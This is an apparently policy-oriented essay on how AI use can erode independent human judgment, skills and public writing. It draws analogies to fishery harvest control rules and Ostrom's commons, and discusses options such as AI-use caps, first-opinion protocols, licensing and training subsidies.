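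Crowd workers who copy the same AI agree almost perfectly, so checking whether workers agree with one another does not expose the copying. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking for agreement that the AI's labels cannot explain. Suppose an AI labels ten comments as rude. Two people who read the comments will tend to disagree with the AI about the same ones, while someone who copied its labels will not disagree with it at all. The method gives copiers a score near zero, but it may not catch workers who form their own view and then combine it with the AI's.

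AI labels can still be better than the human labels they replace. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that AI models agreed with the study's human coders about as often as those coders agreed with each other, while online crowd workers agreed with the coders less. A developer who needs accurate labels might therefore do well to use AI openly, but would still need people to check its labels, and the choice of people matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who liked AI less were more accurate when reviewing its labels because they corrected more of its errors.

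### An AI trained on opinions it has influenced

When people adopt an AI's views and the AI then learns from those people, the process could repeat many times. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment covers one round. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin, Ozdaglar and Siderius, models the process for a whole population. In their model, unlike the model of knowledge collapse, the AI does not make anyone learn less, so any harm comes from how it combines what people already know.

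Everyone starts with an independent, imperfect estimate of the same quantity and then repeatedly averages the opinions of the people they listen to. They eventually agree. The best consensus would be the plain average of the original estimates, but if people listen mainly to their own group, the majority's estimates get too much weight. The AI's output $a_t$ follows a weighted average $m_t$ of people's current opinions:

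$$a_{t+1}=\rho a_t+(1-\rho)m_t.$$

A low $\rho$ means fast updating. People then combine the AI's output with what they hear from others.

In an invented example, the majority group is twice the size of the minority, and people are four times as likely to listen to any given member of their own group as to an outsider. The AI weights everyone's opinion equally. When forming their opinions, members of the majority give the AI a weight of 5%, while members of the minority give it 80%.

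| | Weight of the majority's original estimates in the consensus |
|---|---|
| Best possible consensus | 67% |
| No AI | 75% |
| AI replaces 90% of its output each round | 77% |
| AI replaces 10% of its output each round | 71% |
| AI replaces 1% of its output each round | 67% |

The fast AI learns from opinions that the majority has already shaped and passes them on to the minority. The slow AI mostly preserves the opinions people held before they influenced each other. In this example, the AI improves the consensus only if it replaces less than about a third of its output each round.

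If both groups relied on this AI equally, it would improve the consensus at any updating speed. But a developer may not know who relies on it or how separate the groups are. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that above a certain updating speed, almost no choice of training weights improves the consensus for every pattern of reliance and every level of separation in a given range. This is a strict test because one case without improvement is enough to fail it.

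Slow updating has no downside in the model because no new information arrives after the start. In practice, an AI that updates slowly would repeat outdated facts, as some of Le's models did. Developers could avoid part of this trade-off by updating quickly from sources that the AI has not influenced, such as new measurements.

The paper also compares a single global AI with local ones, each trained on the group with first-hand information about its topic. The local systems improve the consensus on every topic, and replacing them with a global one makes it worse on at least one. A local system works better because it keeps learning from the people who know the subject. However, in the paper's model, the global AI must weight people the same way on every topic. A real language model could rely on doctors for medicine and on farmers for crops, which would give it some of the same advantage.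 The result therefore supports choosing sources by topic more strongly than it supports building many separate models.

### Whether independence returns without the tool

The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from small experiments. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 college students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days. The ChatGPT users' creativity fell back to its original level when they worked without it on days 7 and 30, but their ideas remained more alike than the control group's. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), people who had received strategies from an AI also produced less varied ideas afterwards. They may have remembered the strategies without losing any ability to think for themselves.

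Field evidence supports a loss of independence during AI use but does not yet establish a lasting one, because it mainly concerns people who are still using the tool. The answers on Mechanical Turk show that researchers are receiving less independent data, but not that the workers have become less capable of independent judgment. Xu and Malkin detected four cases of AI use among 50 people on Prolific, and none among 50 others whom they had asked not to use it. That difference could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that a better procedure can restore independence.

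A group of hospitals could test for a lasting loss by having radiologists read the same set of scans without AI, once before adopting it and again every year afterwards. Researchers would need to measure the correlation between the radiologists' errors as well as their accuracy, because the correlation could rise even if each radiologist stayed as accurate as before.

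## Policies modelled on fishing limits

A hospital that tests its radiologists every year without AI could also use the results to decide how much AI they should use. Fishery managers make a similar decision with a harvest control rule, which sets in advance how the permitted catch depends on the measured fish stock.

### How a harvest control rule works

A typical rule has a target, which is the stock managers want, and a lower limit. Boats may take the full harvest above the target and nothing below the limit. Between the two, the permitted share of the full harvest rises in a straight line:

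$$\frac{X-L}{T-L},$$

where $X$ is the measured stock, $T$ the target and $L$ the limit. The US Pacific coast has a version called the 40–10 rule. As *An Evaluation of Rebuilding Policies for U.S. Fisheries* describes it, boats may fish at the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield while the stock is above 40% of its unfished size, and must stop when it is below 10%.

In the earlier example of Gordon's fishery, the unfished stock is 1,000 tonnes and the full rate is 20% of the stock a year. A stock of 250 tonnes is halfway between the limit of 100 and the upper level of 400, so boats may take 10%, or 25 tonnes. The fish add 75 tonnes that year, so the stock grows by 50. A fixed quota stays the same when the stock falls. The most profitable catch, 96 tonnes a year, is sustainable at a stock of 600. But if disease takes the stock below 400, the fish cannot replace 96 tonnes, and boats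 that keep catching that much eventually wipe them out.

Fishery managers who cannot measure a fish stock directly can use an indicator instead. The California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Harvest Control Rules* gives the example of a size limit that takes effect when the average fish in the catch is too young to breed. The department recommends tracking several indicators, because any one of them may be biased, and deciding beforehand what to do when they conflict.

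Agreeing on the response in advance matters because a cut in the catch costs somebody money. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harvest Control Rules* (2016) argues that rules agreed in advance avoid difficult political negotiations after each new stock estimate. Managers can also test a rule in simulations before adopting it.

### The record in fisheries

The broadest evidence comes from Melnychuk and colleagues (2021), who traced the management history of 288 fish stocks (summarised in Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Fishery management is composed of small, concrete actions*). Rebuilding plans, which sharply cut fishing on a depleted stock, helped most. Harvest control rules also reduced overfishing and helped stocks recover, and each additional measure brought further benefit.

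*Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives* compared stocks of bottom-dwelling fish off western North America and found that those under control rules with a lower limit stayed closer to their targets. It warns that most of these stocks were in US waters, so other regional differences could explain the result. For example, US law automatically stops boats from targeting a stock below its limit, while managers in British Columbia have more discretion.

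According to NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024*, 51 US fish stocks have been rebuilt since 2000. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn et al., 2020) reports that scientifically assessed stocks, which supply about half the reported worldwide catch, were increasing on average. Regions with less developed management had three times the harvest rate and half the abundance. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of a control rule, because countries that can afford to assess their stocks can usually also afford to police fishing.

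Even a well-designed rule fails if the stock estimate is too high. *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, 2024) compared estimates for 230 fisheries with later estimates for the same years. The original figures were generally too high for overfished stocks. Some apparent recoveries were "phantom recoveries", in which the stock was low or still shrinking. A control rule would have permitted larger catches in those cases.

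### How good catches hid the decline of the cod

Before Canada closed the northern cod fishery in 1992, trawlers were still catching plenty of fish per hour. *Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries* (Rose and Kulka, 1999) explains that as the stock declined, the remaining cod gathered in dense groups, which trawlers targeted. The catch for a given amount of fishing therefore rose while the population shrank.

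Suppose a fish stock falls from 1,000 tonnes to 200 but crowds into a fifth of its former area. A trawler that can find the fish still catches as many per hour as before, but a survey boat that lowers its net at random places catches only a fifth as many.

AI-assisted results can mislead a clinic in the same way. Suppose its doctors find adenomas in 28% of colonoscopies without AI, and an AI tool adds eight percentage points. If their unaided rate later falls to 22%, their assisted rate is still 30%, higher than before the clinic bought the tool. Like the survey boat, the clinic has to sample at random, by having doctors do some randomly chosen procedures without AI.

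### A control rule for colonoscopy

The following rule is hypothetical, with numbers invented to show how one might work. A clinic sets a target of 27% for its doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate and a limit of 22%, close to the levels before and after AI arrived in the Polish study. If it measures 25%, the rule permits

$$\frac{25-22}{27-22}=60\%$$

of full AI use. Full use cannot mean every procedure, or the clinic would have nothing left to measure. If it means 90 procedures in every 100, the clinic may use AI in 54.

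The measurement is less precise than the rule needs. With 2,000 unaided procedures, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points either way, so the level of use the rule should allow could be anywhere from 22% to 98% of full use. For one doctor with 200 unaided procedures, the margin is six points, which is wider than the distance between the limit and the target. A test on recorded videos would be more precise because every doctor would see the same adenomas, but it would not measure how well they steer the camera.

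Catching fewer fish leaves more in the sea, but using less AI restores skill only if AI caused the loss and practice reverses it. If the rate fell because the patients were younger, a clinic following the rule would give up a useful tool for no benefit. The clinic would therefore need to adjust for its mix of patients and check whether unaided performance improves after it cuts AI use.

### What withholding AI costs patients

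In the trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that gain holds, cutting AI use from 90 to 54 of every 100 procedures would cause doctors to miss adenomas in about three more patients per 100.

Breast screening shows the harm from limiting AI use more clearly. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women in *The Lancet*. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. For every 1,000 cancers, AI-supported screening would find 67 more. If a rule allowed AI for only 60% of women, screening would miss about 27 of those 67.

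Finding more cancers at screening does not by itself prove that women live longer. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, AI also cut staff's reading workload by 44%, so withholding it could lengthen waiting times.

Radiologists could keep in practice by reading a sample of scans alone and recording their findings before looking at the AI's. This would take up some of the time that AI saves, but patients would still benefit from whatever the AI detected. In colonoscopy, the same approach would require a second pass with the camera. Where a second look is easy, a control rule could limit how often people see the AI's answer first, without limiting total AI use.

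### A moratorium followed by a cap

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a rule for a whole community's knowledge. A regulator in their model cannot improve AI advice but can make it less precise by adding random error. Precision is the inverse of the error's variance, so advice with a precision of 0.9 has an error variance of $1/0.9$, or 1.11. Adding error with a variance of 0.89 raises the total variance to 2 and lowers the precision to 0.5.

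The policy has two phases. The regulator first blocks all AI advice, so people have to learn for themselves and rebuild the stock of general knowledge. Once the stock is large enough to sustain itself under the planned cap on AI accuracy, the regulator allows AI again with that cap permanently in place. The cap is set at the accuracy that gives the highest long-run welfare, and it has no effect if the available AI is less accurate than that.

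The Stone Center says that both phases are generally necessary, but according to the paper, a community with enough knowledge can skip the first, the moratorium. In the worked example with a reward elasticity of 5, the share of fully right decisions peaks at a precision of about 0.5. If precision is capped at that level, knowledge recovers from any stock above roughly 0.01. At that stock, people get the general part right only 8% of the time. A community would need a moratorium only if it had already lost almost all its knowledge, and the moratorium would have to be very long, because rebuilding from a stock of 0.005 takes about 140 periods. With other parameters, the tipping point could be higher and the moratorium shorter.

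The moratorium resembles closing a fishery when its stock falls below the limit. The cap is less like a control rule, because it stays fixed even if the stock changes. It also leaves limited room for error. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in very large communities the best cap approaches a fixed fraction of the accuracy at which knowledge collapses, which is 83% when the reward elasticity is 5. A regulator who overestimated the collapse point by more than 20% would then set a cap that caused the collapse. A rule that lowered the cap whenever measured knowledge fell would be safer.

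However, nobody measures the stock of general knowledge, and Kallel and El Louadi stress in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured how sharply people cut their effort either. Professional examinations could substitute for a direct measure of general knowledge if they repeated some questions every year and candidates worked without AI, but they would cover only what examiners already know how to ask.

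The proof also leaves out the harm done by the moratorium. It ranks policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so a pause of any finite length doesn't lower a policy's score, even though patients would go without good advice during those years. And because AI adds no general knowledge in the basic model, the calculation omits any discoveries that a less accurate AI would fail to make.

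Kallel and El Louadi also object that a cap is politically infeasible. A developer that made its own product worse would gain nothing and could lose customers to rivals. Countries would have to agree on a cap, but accuracy has many dimensions and inspectors could not easily verify it abroad. Governments that lead in AI would have the least reason to sign. Regulators also could not reduce the accuracy of models that people have already downloaded to their own computers.

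They concede that a single profession could do more, because several already restrict how people give advice, and that warnings like those on medicines would be easier to introduce than a cap. But they prefer to strengthen the institutions that collect and check human knowledge, such as universities, professional bodies and open repositories. One country can do that alone, and the approach also has the better theoretical support, since better pooling of human knowledge raises welfare at every elasticity in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

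### Paying for public writing

Peyronnet discusses seven remedies for the web. Each either lowers the extraction rate or helps publishers continue to write.

| Remedy | How it works | What someone must measure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral floor | An AI company commits to sending a minimum number of visits back | Pages crawled and visits returned | Proposed |
| Teaser answer | The AI answers the question but leaves the full data on the source page | How much the answer reveals | Proposed |
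| Paid crawling | The publisher charges for each crawler request | Requests and who sent them | Early services exist |
| Flow-indexed licence | Payment depends on how much new content a publisher produces | New content of real value | Proposed |
| Attribution payment | Each answer pays its sources | Each source's contribution | Research methods exist |
| Collective bargaining | Publishers negotiate together | Membership and each member's share | Legal basis for the European press |
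| Enforceable usage signal | A machine-readable file states terms that have legal force | Whether crawlers obey | Draft standards without legal force |

An AI company could start the first two policies, a referral floor and paid crawling, by itself. A referral floor should count visits rather than links, because AI Overviews reduced Wikipedia's traffic despite linking to it. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began testing a per-request charge for crawling in July 2025. As Peyronnet points out, a price alone does not reward quality unless the buyer can tell which pages are worth paying for.

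A flow-indexed licence comes closest to paying for renewal, since a publisher earns nothing extra from its archive. But it also gives publishers a reason to produce more pages, which AI can generate cheaply, so the buyer would have to judge whether a page adds anything new.

Attribution payments usually rely on the Shapley value, which pays each source the average value it adds across every order in which the sources could be added. Suppose an answer uses two facts, one worth 60 that appears on two pages and one worth 40 that appears on a third. The first two pages get 30 each and the third gets 40. If somebody publishes an AI-written copy of the first page, the three pages with the same fact get 20 each. The copier earns as much as the person who found the fact, so the system would also need to establish who published first.

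Licences work better together with a limit on extraction, because payment alone does not stop companies from extracting too much. In Peyronnet's numerical example, two competing companies each choose an extraction rate of 0.615, which leaves the web at 52% of capacity. Suppose licences lead publishers to produce a quarter more new content per unit of revenue. The web would recover to 61% if the companies kept the same extraction rate, but a richer web makes extraction more rewarding, so they both raise their rates to about 0.656 and the web settles at 55%. If they agreed on the rate that a single company would choose, the web would reach 63% without licences.

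Making crawlers easier to block could backfire by leading the best publishers to block them sooner. In the same example, these publishers start to block at an extraction rate of 0.70, but they would start at 0.50 if blocking cost a third as much. The enforceable usage signal therefore needs to let publishers offer access on terms, such as payment or citation, so that they don't have to choose between giving everything away and blocking crawlers entirely.

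US law leaves both sides uncertain. In the January draft of *Market Design for AI*, Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani describe two 2025 rulings on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. One court held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but not on copies it had downloaded from pirate sites. Another accepted Meta's use of pirated books but warned that better evidence might have changed the outcome. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive requires online services to get press publishers' permission for some uses of their work, which gives publishers a basis for bargaining together.

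In a draft paper, Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani argue that stronger copyright would not be enough, because a dominant AI company would still pay creators too little. They propose an intermediary like the societies that collect royalties for musicians. It would set a minimum price and charge AI companies a large fixed fee for access plus a small fee for each additional unit of data. It would also deduct a share of every creator's usage revenue to pay a bonus for original work.

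This design assumes that the intermediary knows how original each work is and what it cost to make, but creators would have a strong incentive to exaggerate both. Governance is also a source of conflict, because a majority of conventional creators could vote to abolish the bonus. The draft considers giving more votes to creators whose work is more distinctive, but describes its proposal as preliminary.

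Wikimedia Enterprise already lets technology companies pay for structured access to Wikipedia's content. Vincent and Pham want AI companies to go further by making users' data portable and more of it public. Solutions from private coding sessions would then be available to people who once looked for answers on Stack Overflow. Vincent and Pham also suggest publicly funded computing for running models, so that access to them does not depend on a company's prices. Neither proposal would pay writers directly, and private sessions would need careful editing before anyone could publish them.

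### Keeping people in practice

US and European rules already require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck and colleagues' simulator study averaged well over that minimum, yet a quarter of them fell short of their licence's standard. A minimum amount of practice is easy to check but may be too low to preserve the skill. A regular test without the tool measures the skill directly, and lets people who keep it with little practice skip unnecessary exercises.

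Required practice can help experienced people only if they are already employed. Beginners need someone to train them. In the earlier example, AI cut the value of a junior's routine work by 50, and her firm could no longer afford to pay her while she trained. A subsidy of 50 would let the firm pay her 20 again.

Such a subsidy also goes to firms that would have trained people anyway. If it raises the number of trainees from 800 to 1,000, the government spends 50,000 for 200 extra trainees, or 250 per extra trainee. Paying only for trainees above a firm's past average would cost less, but it would penalise firms that had always trained many. Since 2017 the United Kingdom has instead charged employers with large pay bills a levy that they can use to fund apprenticeships, so those that train nobody still contribute.

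Growth in Ide's model depends on how many trainees work beside the best experts, so counting trainees is not enough either. A subsidy based on that model would pay the best experts to take more trainees. A government would have trouble identifying those experts, but a hospital or law firm might already know who they are.

Tools that teach are available now and are easier to introduce than a limit on AI use. However, the guided tutor in Bastani and colleagues' experiment only prevented a loss. A student who dislikes hints can also open another chatbot and ask for the answer. Schools can restrict the tool during supervised lessons, as in Google's trial in Sierra Leone. Employers have less control over how people work at home, but they could set an unaided test at the end of training, which would give learners a reason to choose hints whichever tool they used.

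### Protecting independent judgment

Having reviewers record an opinion before they see AI advice is the cheapest of these remedies. The software can hide the advice until a reviewer has entered an answer, then save both that answer and her final one. An employer can then see how often she was right alone, how often the AI changed her mind, and whether the change helped. If she answers carelessly because she knows the advice is coming, her first answers will become less accurate, and the employer can detect this by checking them in cases whose outcomes later become known.

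Reviewers do not have to give a first opinion on every case. If a first opinion takes three minutes and a hospital reads 100,000 scans a year, covering all of them takes 5,000 hours, while covering a random tenth takes 500. The sample is enough to track the group's accuracy and the correlation between its members' errors, but the AI can still influence judgment in the other cases. A hospital should require a first opinion every time if a single missed error could be serious.

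Using varied systems is harder to get right. Kohli's nine models came from seven families but together were only about as informative as two independent judges, so a rule requiring several suppliers could add cost with little benefit. A buyer should instead test candidate systems on the same cases with known answers and choose accurate ones that make different mistakes. The buyer would need to repeat the test after each update. A developer that collects human ratings may gain more from the first opinion of a person who has not seen any model's rating than from another model.

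### What each kind of rule has to measure

Fishery economists have several ways to stop overfishing. In Gordon's example, the fishery earns most with 16 boats and a stock of 600 tonnes. A regulator could set a quota of 96 tonnes, or charge each boat 40 a year on top of its running cost of 20. With the charge, boats would stop joining the fishery once the value of each boat's yearly catch fell to 60, which happens when the stock is 600 tonnes. Or the government could give the whole fishery to one owner, who would choose to run 16 boats without being told to.

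The quota and the levy require different information. If the fish breed half as fast as the regulator thinks, a quota of 96 tonnes exceeds the maximum sustainable yield and destroys the stock. Under the levy, 600 tonnes of fish still remain, because boats stop fishing when fish become scarce. But to set the levy, the regulator has to know the price of fish and the cost of a boat. A levy on AI use would lack this automatic correction, because an AI tool does not become more expensive to use as its users lose skill.

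| Approach | Possible use for AI | What it must measure | How people could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | Limit the share of work done with AI | Unaided performance and AI use | Use AI on a personal device |
| Levy | Charge AI companies for answers that replace visits, or firms that train nobody | The harm from each answer or missing trainee | Move abroad or relabel ordinary work as training |
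| Property right | Require a licence to copy text | Who owns the text and who copied it | Crawl under a false name |
| Community rule | Let editors or professions set their own standards | Members' conduct | Operate outside the community |

Property rights suit text better than skill, because a publisher can own an article, but a firm does not own the lawyers it trains and cannot charge a rival that hires them. None of the first three approaches suits independent judgment well, because the harm depends on whether people make the same mistakes, which no one can tell from a single transaction.

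The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that people who share a resource often manage it without private owners or a government regulator. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers listed the good fishing sites, drew lots for them each September and moved to the next site every day. Nobody had to count the fish to enforce this system, because each fisher knew whose turn it was at the best site and had a reason to object if somebody else was there.

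Ostrom studied many such cases and identified principles that lasting arrangements tend to share. The group and the resource have clear boundaries, the rules suit local conditions, and the people who follow them can help change them. Members monitor each other, and penalties start small and increase with repeated offences. The group has a cheap way to settle disputes, and the government respects its right to organise. Several layers of such groups manage large resources.

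Wikipedia already works partly like this. Editors write the rules, watch each other's changes and warn offenders before blocking them. Kallel and El Louadi suggest similar institutions for validated knowledge, with clear standards for what counts as a contribution and recognition that grows as people contribute more. Their proposal adds rewards to Ostrom's scheme, which relied on penalties, and could replace some of the reputation that volunteers lose when fewer people visit a site.

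A profession could likewise decide which tasks its trainees must do alone, since its members know better than a regulator which tasks teach the most. But it can also use training rules to keep newcomers out and fees high, so someone outside the profession should check that the tasks build skill.

Community rules work less well against AI companies. The fishers at Alanya met every day and had to live with each other, whereas a crawler's owner may be on another continent and need nothing more from a site it has copied. Wikipedia's editors can reject a bad AI-written article, but they cannot make a chatbot send readers back to the site. That would require a contract or a law, and someone with access to the company's records to check whether the visits arrived.
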